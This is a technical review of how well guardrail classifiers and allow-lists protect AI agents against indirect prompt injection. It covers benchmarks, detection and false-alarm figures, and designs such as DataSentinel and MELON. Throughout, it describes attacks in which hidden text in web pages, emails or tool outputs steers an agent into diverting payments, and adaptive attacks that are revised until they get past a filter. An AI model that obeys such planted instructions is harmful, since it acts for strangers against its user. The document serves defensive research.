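# Allow-lists and guardrail classifiers against prompt injection: how reliable they are

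## How hidden instructions reach an agent's tools, and where the two filters stand

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search an inbox, open a web page or move money. Strangers write much of the text these tools return, and some of it contains instructions meant for the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, to make it act for the attacker instead of the user. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing Chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser.

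Two filters are commonly used against prompt injection, and they act at different points in the agent's loop. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that reads content before the agent does and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. An allow-list is a fixed list of permitted tools, commands, destinations or values, and the software around the agent blocks everything not on it.

### The loop, one step at a time

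*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test suite for research on prompt injection. In one of its tasks, a user asks a banking assistant to pay the bill in a file named "bill-december-2023.txt". One attacker in the suite wants as much money as possible sent to their own account. In a quieter variant, someone other than the user might write a message asking for the bill money to go to a different account.

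1. The user's request enters the context, which is the whole text the model reads before each decision. The developer's instructions and the descriptions of the available tools are already there.
2. The model writes a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments: open a file, with the file name as the argument. Ordinary software runs the call.
3. The tool output, in this case the text of the bill with an amount and an account number, joins the end of the context.
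4. The model reads everything again and writes another call, perhaps a search of the user's messages for anything about this bill. The search returns the stranger's message with the other account number, and that joins the context too.
5. The model writes the payment call. It takes the amount from the bill, and it takes the recipient from either the bill or the message.
6. The software makes the transfer, a confirmation comes back, and the model stops and reports to the user.

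Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write this loop as a recurrence in *AGENTSYS*. Without the model's own reasoning, it is c(k) = c(k−1) + a(k) + y(k), where c is the context, a(k) is the tool call in round k, y(k) is its output, and the plus sign means "followed by". The model chooses each call from c(k−1) alone, and nothing in the formula ranks the user's words above a stranger's.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, whereas a database can receive its commands separately from the values they work on. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP. Fogel said that system instructions, user queries and retrieved content reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and that no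 reliable mechanism enforces a boundary of privilege between them. Developers mark where a tool output begins and ends, but the model processes those marks as more text.

Text that enters the context in round one is still there in round four, so the model reads an early injection again before every later decision. When Wen and colleagues tested an agent with no defence on four-round tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the injection first appeared in round one, 15.4% in round two, 5.9% in round three and never in round four. They attribute the decline to re-reading, which is plausible, but a later injection also has fewer remaining calls to divert, and the tasks behind each figure may differ in other ways.

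### Injections on the open web

Most of what researchers know about injection comes from simulated inboxes and bank accounts. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the best count from outside the laboratory in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injections, added material from two services that scan internet-facing machines, and reviewed the matches. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were genuine injections, on about 11,700 pages. The rest were mostly innocent text, such as tutorials and articles about injection, which suggests that injections are hard to screen for. About 70% of the genuine injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays.

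Many of the 15,000 injections were meant to protect content or unmask bots, and site operators had themselves placed about four fifths of the injections in the main web crawl. Alibaba Cloud also sent AI agents prompts that sought local data, as part of its measures against abuse, but said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). When Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages with injections to summarise, compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the structure of the page.

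Some cases are also openly malicious. Google found 32% more of these in a web archive from February 2026 than in one from November 2025, though most were crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the case most like the diverted bill, in which the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

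### Where the filters stand and what each must get right

In the recurrence, the guardrail classifier checks the tool output y(k) before it joins the context, and the allow-list checks the tool call a(k) before any software runs it. For the diverted payment to go through, the stranger's message has to pass the classifier, the model has to act on it, and the resulting call has to pass the allow-list.

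*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for classifiers. The classifier, typically a small model trained on examples of injected and harmless text, screens every tool output. When it flags one, the system either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human. Developers like this arrangement because it requires no change to the agent or its model.

A guardrail classifier has to judge what a text means. Suppliers do change banks, and an honest message about a new account can read exactly like a dishonest one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email's wording cannot establish whether the head did approve it. The right action also depends on what the user wants. If an email asks the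 assistant to confirm receipt of a contract, the assistant should reply if the user has asked for such confirmations, but not if the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox. A classifier that is given the email but not the user's request cannot distinguish these cases. Some designs do give the classifier the request, and Liu tested two general-purpose models in that role.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always supply a claim that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the claim when it decides whether to act. It is much weaker when the agent can, for instance by consulting a record of the supplier's account that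 the user saved last year.

An allow-list checks only whether an action is permitted. Ordinary code outside the model can do this by comparing the call with the list. The check is deterministic, meaning it gives the same answer for the same call every time, so rephrasing the message doesn't help an attacker at this point. But a permitted action may not be one the user wants. If the list holds only tool names, it must include the payment tool for the assistant to pay any bills, so the diverted payment passes too. A list of approved accounts would stop that payment, but it would also block payment of the first bill from any new supplier.

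Wen and colleagues separate attacks that change which tool the agent calls from attacks that change the data it passes to a tool. A list of permitted tool names can catch an attack that brings in a forbidden tool. It can't catch within-tool hijacking, which keeps the permitted tool but changes one of its arguments, as in the diverted bill. An allow-list also can't catch an injection that changes only the agent's answer, such as a summary that leaves out a bad review, because no tool call carries out the attack.

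Model developers have a third kind of defence, which is to train the model itself to ignore instructions that arrive inside retrieved content.

### Measuring success and failure

Four rates describe how well a filter does.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | All attack attempts |
| Detection rate | Injected items that the classifier flags | All injected items |
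| False-alarm rate | Harmless items that the filter flags or blocks | All harmless items |
| Task completion | Legitimate tasks that the agent still finishes with the defence switched on | All legitimate tasks |

Detection rate measures the classifier alone, while attack success rate measures the whole system, so neither can be inferred from the other. The model may ignore an injection that the classifier misses. In the original AgentDojo tests, attacks on the best-performing agents of 2024 succeeded in less than 25% of cases without any filter. A low attack success rate may also mean that the model isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that weaker models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. It is therefore more useful to compare the same agent with and without the filter.

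A classifier returns a score, and whoever deploys it sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Liu reports the detection rate at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless outputs, because an agent meets far more harmless outputs than injected ones. For example, suppose one output in a thousand contains an injection, and a classifier detects 90% of injections at that false-alarm rate. Over 100,000 outputs, it catches 90 injections and raises 999 false alarms, or about eleven for every injection caught.

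False alarms also add up within a task, so a low rate per output can still block many tasks. Liu counts a task as blocked if the classifier flags any of the task's harmless outputs. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per output would block nearly 10% of tasks that involve ten outputs, and a 5% rate would block 40%. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain kinds of output, so these figures are only rough guides.

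AgentDojo reports "benign utility", the share of tasks the agent completes without attacks, and "utility under attack", the share of attacked cases in which it does the user's task correctly and causes no side effect for the attacker. The two measures can differ. For example, a classifier that drops the bill because someone has tampered with it stops the attack but also leaves the bill unpaid.

All these rates depend on who is attacking. A static attack comes from a fixed published set and stays the same whatever the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the text to get past the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which the attacker tries candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. A person, a search program or another language model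 can do the revising. The attacker may know everything about the defended system or see only its final outputs.

Nasr and colleagues hold that only adaptive testing can support a claim of robustness. A developer can nearly always build something that stops a known list of attacks, but a real attacker doesn't have to use that list. Static tests do measure protection against copied attacks, which is useful because many real attackers may be lazy, and the crude injections that Google found support this for now. But static tests overstate protection against someone who wants to get into one particular system, so Liu treats the detection rates from static attacks as upper bounds.

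### The test suites

Four suites supply many of the published figures, and they measure different things.

AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking) with attackers' goals to create 629 security cases. Code checks the final state of the inbox or bank account to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed, since a language model acting as judge might itself be manipulated by the injection.

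*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark that places instructions serving 250 attacker goals in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers about code. It tests whether the model follows these instructions in its written answer. It involves no tool calls, so its results provide little evidence about allow-lists.

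τ-bench contains no attacks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built it to test customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, and it scores a task by comparing the final database with the correct one, along with any information the customer needed. It suits the measurement of false alarms and task completion. To measure detection on it, Liu had to add injections, and put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write.

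*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 cases of adaptive attacks spread over many turns, in 28 environments. Three of its five attack types work through content the agent reads, for example by planting false preferences in its long-term memory. In the other two, the user is the attacker, so its overall score reflects more than prompt injection.

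## How guardrail classifiers screen retrieved content

A guardrail classifier runs each time a tool returns text, such as the stranger's message with a new account number in the banking example. The surrounding software fits the text to the classifier's window and acts if the classifier's score exceeds a threshold.

### From tool output to score

The open detectors that Liu compared can read 512 to 2,048 tokens at once, and a long email thread or web page easily exceeds that. Most cut the text off at the limit, so the agent may read a later instruction that the detector never scored. Meta's Prompt Guard models instead split long text into 512-token segments. Another detector, Sheltron, uses overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, which makes it less likely that a boundary will cut an instruction in two. For both, Liu used the highest segment score as the score for the whole text.

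Splitting a page into segments lets the classifier cover the whole text, but each segment adds another chance of a false alarm, as each output in a task does. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless page of 20 segments would trigger at least one 18% of the time.

Commercial services also limit input length. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a preview page for its classifier of the same name, lists a maximum of 10,000 characters per call. Longer input produces an error, so the caller has to split it into chunks. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway between applications and model providers that sends each chunk in a separate call. If Microsoft's service fails or times out, the gateway blocks the request by default rather than letting unscreened text through.

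Format also affects a classifier's score. Tool outputs are often records full of field names and punctuation, unlike the prose in many training sets. PIGuard, a small open classifier from 2025, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's harmless message, "Password updated." Stripping the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its detection rate.

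A small classifier's score is usually the probability it assigns to the label "injection". A general language model has no such label, so Liu asked it a yes-or-no question and computed the score as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a guardrail classifier scores ten tool outputs. The six harmless ones score 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, and the four injected ones score 0.35, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 catches three injections and raises one false alarm. Raising it to 0.85 removes the false alarm but misses two injections. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all four, with two false alarms. No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because one harmless output scores higher than two of the injected ones.

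How many more injections a stricter threshold misses depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. The table applies Liu's AgentDojo rates to 1,000 tool outputs, ten of which contain injections. It compares PIGuard with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that Liu prompted to detect injections.

| Detector | Threshold | Injections caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Default (0.5) | 7.3 | 198 |
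| PIGuard | Set for 1% false alarms | 0.2 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Default (0.5) | 7.8 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Set for 1% false alarms | 5.7 | 10 |

At the default threshold, the two classifiers catch about the same number of injections. But PIGuard gives many of its highest scores to harmless outputs, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them misses nearly all injections.

Liu set the 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which overstates the detectors' performance because a real deployment has to choose its threshold in advance. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) describe a practical way to do this, which is to score the application's own normal traffic and pick the threshold that flags 1% of it. This method requires no examples of attacks but assumes that the traffic contains few of them. Thresholds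 taken from other applications can fail badly. In their tests, a simple word-based filter caught 87% of successful attacks in new applications when they set its threshold on the new traffic, but 38% when they reused a threshold from other applications.

### What happens after a flag

When a classifier flags a tool's output, the simplest response is to drop it. An agent searching a user's messages for a bill might then wrongly report that none mention it. Replacing the output with a short notice avoids this, because the agent can tell the user that something is missing. Both methods also remove any legitimate content around the injection. If a search returns ten legitimate messages and one containing an injection, the agent loses all eleven unless the software screens each message separately.

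Even when a filter correctly flags an injection, it can keep the agent from completing the user's task. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 as a filter for an agent running Google's Gemma model on AgentDojo. Without attacks, the agent completed 84.5% of user tasks with or without the filter. Under attack, the filter cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

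A system can also pass the text on with a warning. The agent keeps the information, but safety again depends on the model ignoring instructions in the text, which the classifier was added because models don't do reliably. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a technique called Spotlighting, which in effect puts a warning on all external text. The software marks or encodes the text and instructs the model not to obey anything inside it.

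Stopping the task when the classifier flags an injection is the most cautious response. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even with a perfect classifier, an agent that did this would complete none of the attacked tasks, including those in which it would have ignored the injection anyway. Anyone who can email the user could also halt the agent at will. Letting a person decide whether to continue avoids some of these failures if flags are rare enough for the person to read them properly.

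Larger systems often send flagged outputs to a slower, more accurate check, so a false alarm uses extra computing time before it can make a user's task fail. Kale and Vishwanath estimated this extra time for traffic in which 1% of tool outputs contain attacks. With a conventionally trained detector at the default threshold, about 315,000 of every million outputs went to the second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each.

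### The main designs

The designs differ most in the information they use, and above all in whether it includes the user's request.

| Design | User's request | Earlier context | Agent's proposed tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | Usually no | No | No |
| Language-model judge | Yes | Not in Liu's version | No |
| Activation probe | Yes, indirectly | Yes, indirectly | No |
| DataSentinel | No | No | No |
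| MELON | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The text classifiers in Liu's set have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them small enough to run on every tool output. Meta calls the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 "22M" and "86M", although Liu lists their full sizes as 71 million and 279 million parameters. PIGuard has 184 million.

The design relies on injections being recognisable from their text and resembling the training examples. Developers of some newer detectors have therefore designed them around the kinds of text agents read. Horizon-Labs, for instance, trains its 308-million-parameter detector on public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Sheltron takes a label for the text's source as well as the text itself. In Liu's tests, labelling AgentDojo's outputs as tool results rather than "other" cut false alarms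 from 28.6% to 10.6%. Neither change gives the classifier the user's request. When Liu added the request to Sheltron's input, a use its developers do not document, false alarms went up.

**Language-model judges.** Liu gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and must process every output. Kale and Vishwanath put the time for such detectors at around a second per item.

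The judge can use the request, but its verdict depends heavily on what it is asked. Liu's prompt told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people, which is sensible for an inbox, where such requests are common. That instruction probably also lets through a polite note about a supplier's new bank account. The judge is not given the earlier tool outputs, which might show a different account number. Because the judge is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, an injection can target it as well as the agent.

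**Activation probes.** As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations, or hidden states. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Kale and Vishwanath's version uses the activations at the last token before the agent begins its reply, when the model has already processed the request and everything the tools have returned. The probe adds very little computation because the agent's model has already produced the activations.

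A probe depends on two assumptions: that an injection leaves a distinctive pattern in the activations, and that training picks out this pattern rather than something correlated with it. Kale and Vishwanath show that the second assumption easily fails. In the standard test, seven simple statistics about the position in the conversation and the length of the text ranked injected moments above harmless ones 91% to 98% of the time, without using the model. At the default threshold, conventional probes flagged a median of 80% of harmless moments that matched an attacked moment in task and position. Adding matched harmless cases to the training data and changing the fitting method reduced this to 17% in familiar applications.

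Probes also require access to the model's internals, so they suit the model's developer or a team that hosts an open model. Their labels record whether the agent has read an injection, not whether it will follow it. Microsoft's TaskTracker, a research system, also uses activations, but compares them before and after the model reads external text.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's vulnerability to prompt injection to detect injected instructions. The software tells a separate detection model to repeat a secret seven-character key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the tool output. If the key is missing from the reply, the tool output has presumably diverted the model, so the software flags that output.

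An ordinary model may resist an injection that would fool the agent, so the team trains the detection model to be *more* easily diverted. The training has the form of a game:

min over g of { average of max over x of [−ℓ(k, g(x)) − α ℓ(y, f(x))] + β × average of ℓ(k, g(clean text)) }

Here g is the detection model, f is the application's model, k is the key, y is the output the attacker wants, and x is text containing an injection. The loss ℓ gets smaller as a model's output gets closer to the target text, and α and β are weights. The inner maximum simulates an attacker looking for text that diverts the application's model but still lets the detection model repeat the key. The outer minimum adjusts the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key on such text but repeats it on clean text. Training alternates between these steps for three rounds and takes about three hours on one graphics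 processor.

The standard version uses a 7-billion-parameter model and takes about 1.6 seconds per check, roughly a tenth of the 15.3 seconds the application's model needed for a task. A 1-billion-parameter version takes 0.7 seconds. The team reports almost no errors on known attacks, but it tested the classifier on tasks such as spam detection and summarisation rather than on the outputs of an agent's tools.

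DataSentinel relies on an injection acting as an instruction. A false account number in an otherwise ordinary bill contains no instruction, so the detection model should still return the key and the injection would be missed. DataSentinel might also flag a legitimate email that asks its reader to do something, because the model is trained to be easily diverted. The user's request could help distinguish these cases, but DataSentinel doesn't use it.

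MELON, by Zhu and colleagues, is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the attacker's text and hardly at all on the user's request. It tests for this by running the agent a second time without the request.

1. After a tool returns its output, the agent proposes its next tool call as usual, but the software holds the call back.
2. In a second run, the software replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It also merges the tool outputs so far into one text.
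3. The software stores any tool calls from this second run and keeps them for later rounds, because the ordinary run may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's.
4. It converts the calls from both runs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the similarity between a proposed call and any stored call is above 0.8, it stops the agent.

An injection that produces a call only in the second run triggers no alarm, because the real agent did not act on it. This is a considerable advantage over screening the text alone. The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls and therefore the cost, though the two runs can happen in parallel.

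MELON can raise false alarms when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. On AgentDojo it raised nine, all on tasks such as carrying out a to-do list from a web page. Zhu and colleagues count these cases as genuine security risks, because the user has not checked the instructions. That is a fair warning, but the user did ask for the work. A legitimate bill may cause the same problem, since it contains an instruction to pay a certain amount to a certain account, and both runs might propose the payment.

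MELON also misses attacks that need no tool call. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 73% worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

"Provable" in the paper's full title refers to an extended version of the defence that uses many neutral prompts. If the expected similarity score is on the correct side of the threshold by a gap of d, the chance of an error with n prompts is at most exp(−2nd²). With 100 prompts and a gap of 0.2, that is about 3 in 10,000. But the bound assumes that an attack's expected similarity is above the threshold, and an attacker would try to bring it below. A hundred extra runs per step would also be far too expensive for most agents.

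### The classifiers that vendors describe

Microsoft says it trained Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. The company calls the classifier probabilistic, meaning it makes attacks less likely to succeed but may not catch every one. It describes deterministic detection as an open research problem. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to expect some attacks to succeed and warns that such classifiers may occasionally block legitimate actions.

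Customers have less control over the classifier than the open designs would give them. According to Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Prompt Shields returns one true-or-false value for whether it detected an attack and another for whether it filtered the content. The documented response contains no score that a customer could set a threshold for. To handle false positives, Microsoft suggests logging detections without blocking, or exempting trusted sources from the scan. Exempting a source is safe only if strangers can't write to it, which rules out a company's own inbox.

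For agents, however, Microsoft's overview of guardrails lists blocking as the only response, so logging alone isn't an option. Scanning of tool outputs is still a preview feature, and developers have to switch it on. A guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on its underlying model, and if the agent's guardrail has no control for tool outputs, the agent reads them unscreened.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in June that Google uses classifiers in Gemini, its AI assistant, to filter out malicious instructions before the assistant responds. According to daily.dev's summary of a later Google post, Google expands newly discovered attacks into synthetic examples and retrains the classifiers on them. For Chrome, where Gemini can act on web pages, Dataconomy (2025) lists an injection classifier, a model that checks web addresses, and a step that asks for the user's approval before Gemini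 makes purchases or sends messages.

Chrome also has a "User Alignment Critic", a second model that evaluates the agent's proposed actions in isolation from malicious prompts, according to The Hacker News (December 2025). Like MELON, it checks what the agent is about to do, so it can catch an injection that the classifier missed. However, it has limited information for determining whether an action serves the user.

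Anthropic runs activation probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, cited by Kale and Vishwanath. Meta distributes Prompt Guard 2 as a first scanner in its open-source LlamaFirewall system, so outsiders can run it and test it directly on an agent's own tool outputs. Liu's comparison includes Prompt Guard 2 but leaves out commercial services such as Prompt Shields because their models are closed.

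## How well classifiers detect known injections, and what false alarms cost

In an October 2026 study by Liu, a guardrail classifier's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Liu tested whether public benchmark scores, which developers often use to choose a classifier, predict how the classifier behaves on the text an agent reads. The study covered fifteen open detectors and two general-purpose language models acting as judges, on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA.

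### Detection on three benchmarks

AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, which gave 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. None of the outputs contained an injection, so every flag was a false alarm.

Liu created injected outputs by planting published attacks in the data and rerunning the same calls, then labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A simpler method, searching each output for the attack text, had failed because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output. The search missed every copy of one common attack, mislabelling those outputs as harmless, so correct detections of them would have counted as false alarms.

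The AgentDojo attacks used three of the suite's own templates, and the τ-bench attacks came from InjecAgent, another published test suite. The detection rates below are measured at the threshold where each detector flags 1% of the harmless text in the same benchmark. The last two columns instead use the default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked |
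|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
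| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | – |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between those two benchmarks is 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between the two agent benchmarks it is 0.28, which could easily be chance with fifteen detectors. Only Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught more than 70% of injections on both.

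False-alarm rates are more predictable, though they range from zero to 93.1%, the rate for a 2023 detector called JasperLS on τ-bench. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. However, false-alarm rates on ordinary prose are a poor guide to rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, which requires no attacks.

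A high detection rate at the default threshold can also be misleading, because some detectors often flag outputs that strangers can write in, even when those outputs are clean. Of AgentDojo's 339 outputs, 144 have a place for an injection. ProtectAI v2 flagged 59% of these when they contained one. Liu's counts imply that it also flagged about 44% of the same outputs when they were clean, compared with 20% of the other 195. Adding an injection therefore raised the rate by only about 15 percentage points. PIGuard flagged 73% of the 144 outputs with an injection and about 42% without one.

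The judges did reasonably well on tool outputs without any special training. Llama-3.1-8B's training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so the model can't have memorised the attacks. But its 55.3% on AgentDojo is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. The test has 195 harmless outputs, each counted three times, once per attack template, so the two or so highest-scoring outputs set the 1% threshold. The same problem affects every detector's AgentDojo figure to some degree.

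### Why the rankings change

Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs with the same form as its training inputs, and that having seen the attack's wording matters much less. The best evidence comes from PIGuard, whose published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and answers about code), with and without attacks. Liu's main BIPIA test used only attack strings absent from this data, and PIGuard still caught 95.1%, compared with 97.9% when the test included familiar strings. The new attacks came from the same generator and were in the same kinds of document.

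PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts outside any tool output. Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on the instructions therefore showed no benefit, though with only nine new instructions, the test could have missed a small one.

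Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on examples that include instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the agent-related datasets used to train it for attacks from the three benchmarks and found none, but the search could detect only exact copies and may have missed paraphrases.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar effect in classifiers that read a model's activations. Fomin trained them on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless text. When the test examples came from the same datasets, a classifier ranked a random malicious text above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the figure fell to 91.2%. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to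 get the answer right.

The form of the training data doesn't explain everything, however. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught 69.4%. The detectors also differ in size, age and design, and only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have published enough training data for an audit. The wording of the attacks probably matters too. AgentDojo's templates address the model directly and tell it to ignore its instructions, much like the direct attacks in Prismor's training data. Prismor missed most of the InjecAgent instructions in τ-bench, which are less like those attacks.

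Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. BIPIA includes injected instructions to do harmless but unrelated tasks. PIGuard caught 93% of these and the first version of Prompt Guard 39%, but no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught more than 60% of attacks on code but 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's question. Liu asked the judge only about unrequested actions and tasks. A broader question might have caught more attacks, probably with more false alarms.

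These are all static attacks in simulated systems, and an adaptive attacker would lower every detection rate. Liu chose where to put the τ-bench injections, and a different place, such as a product review, might have favoured other detectors. Real web pages and long documents are messier than the short records in either agent benchmark. The false-alarm rates will also change in a real deployment because they depend on format, though not on the attacker.

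### From false alarms to interrupted tasks

If errors are independent, a classifier with false-alarm rate f per output interrupts a share 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of harmless tasks in which the agent reads n outputs. At a 1% rate, that is about 9.6% of tasks with ten outputs and 39% of tasks with 50. To interrupt no more than 1% of ten-output tasks, the rate per output has to be about 0.1%.

Liu's data allow a check of the independence assumption. At AgentDojo's average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula predicts that ProtectAI v2 would interrupt 71% of tasks, and the measured figure is 69.1%. For PIGuard, it predicts about 71%, compared with a measured 59.8%. The largest error is for the first Prompt Guard, with 74% predicted and 53.6% measured. False alarms that cluster in one task interrupt it only once, and tasks vary in length, both of which lower the true figure. The formula therefore somewhat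 overestimates interruptions, but it is close enough for planning.

A detector can raise no false alarms on a small test and still raise enough in use to matter. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. At that rate, it would interrupt nearly 9% of tasks with ten outputs. On τ-bench's larger set, Horizon-Labs wrongly flagged 0.7% of outputs, which would have blocked 1.6% of tasks. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 had the best record, with no false alarms on either set.

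### How many flags are real

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common injections are. If one output in 1,000 contains an injection and a classifier catches 80% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, a million outputs produce 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. About 7% of the flags are correct.

The frequency of injections is uncertain and varies widely between sources. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*). On the public web, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among the 1.2 billion addresses in their main crawl, or about one in 124,000. The table keeps the 80% detection rate and the 1% false-alarm rate and changes only the frequency.

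| Frequency of injections | Caught, per million outputs | False alarms, per million outputs | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (résumés) | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 124,000 (web pages) | 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% |

The web figure is probably too low, because a search for known phrases misses injections with other wording. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker who targets one person's inbox can make injections common there. Still, a false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for most uses where a person has to check each flag. If one input in 1,000 contains an injection, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of flags that are correct from 7% to 44%.

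Zhang and colleagues also tested existing detectors on 10,000 of the real résumés, 100 of which contained injections. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 5 of the 100 and raised 6 false alarms. DataSentinel checks whether a text diverts a deliberately vulnerable model, and its developers had reported almost no errors on known attacks. In this test, it caught 87 of the 100 but also flagged well over 9,000 harmless résumés.

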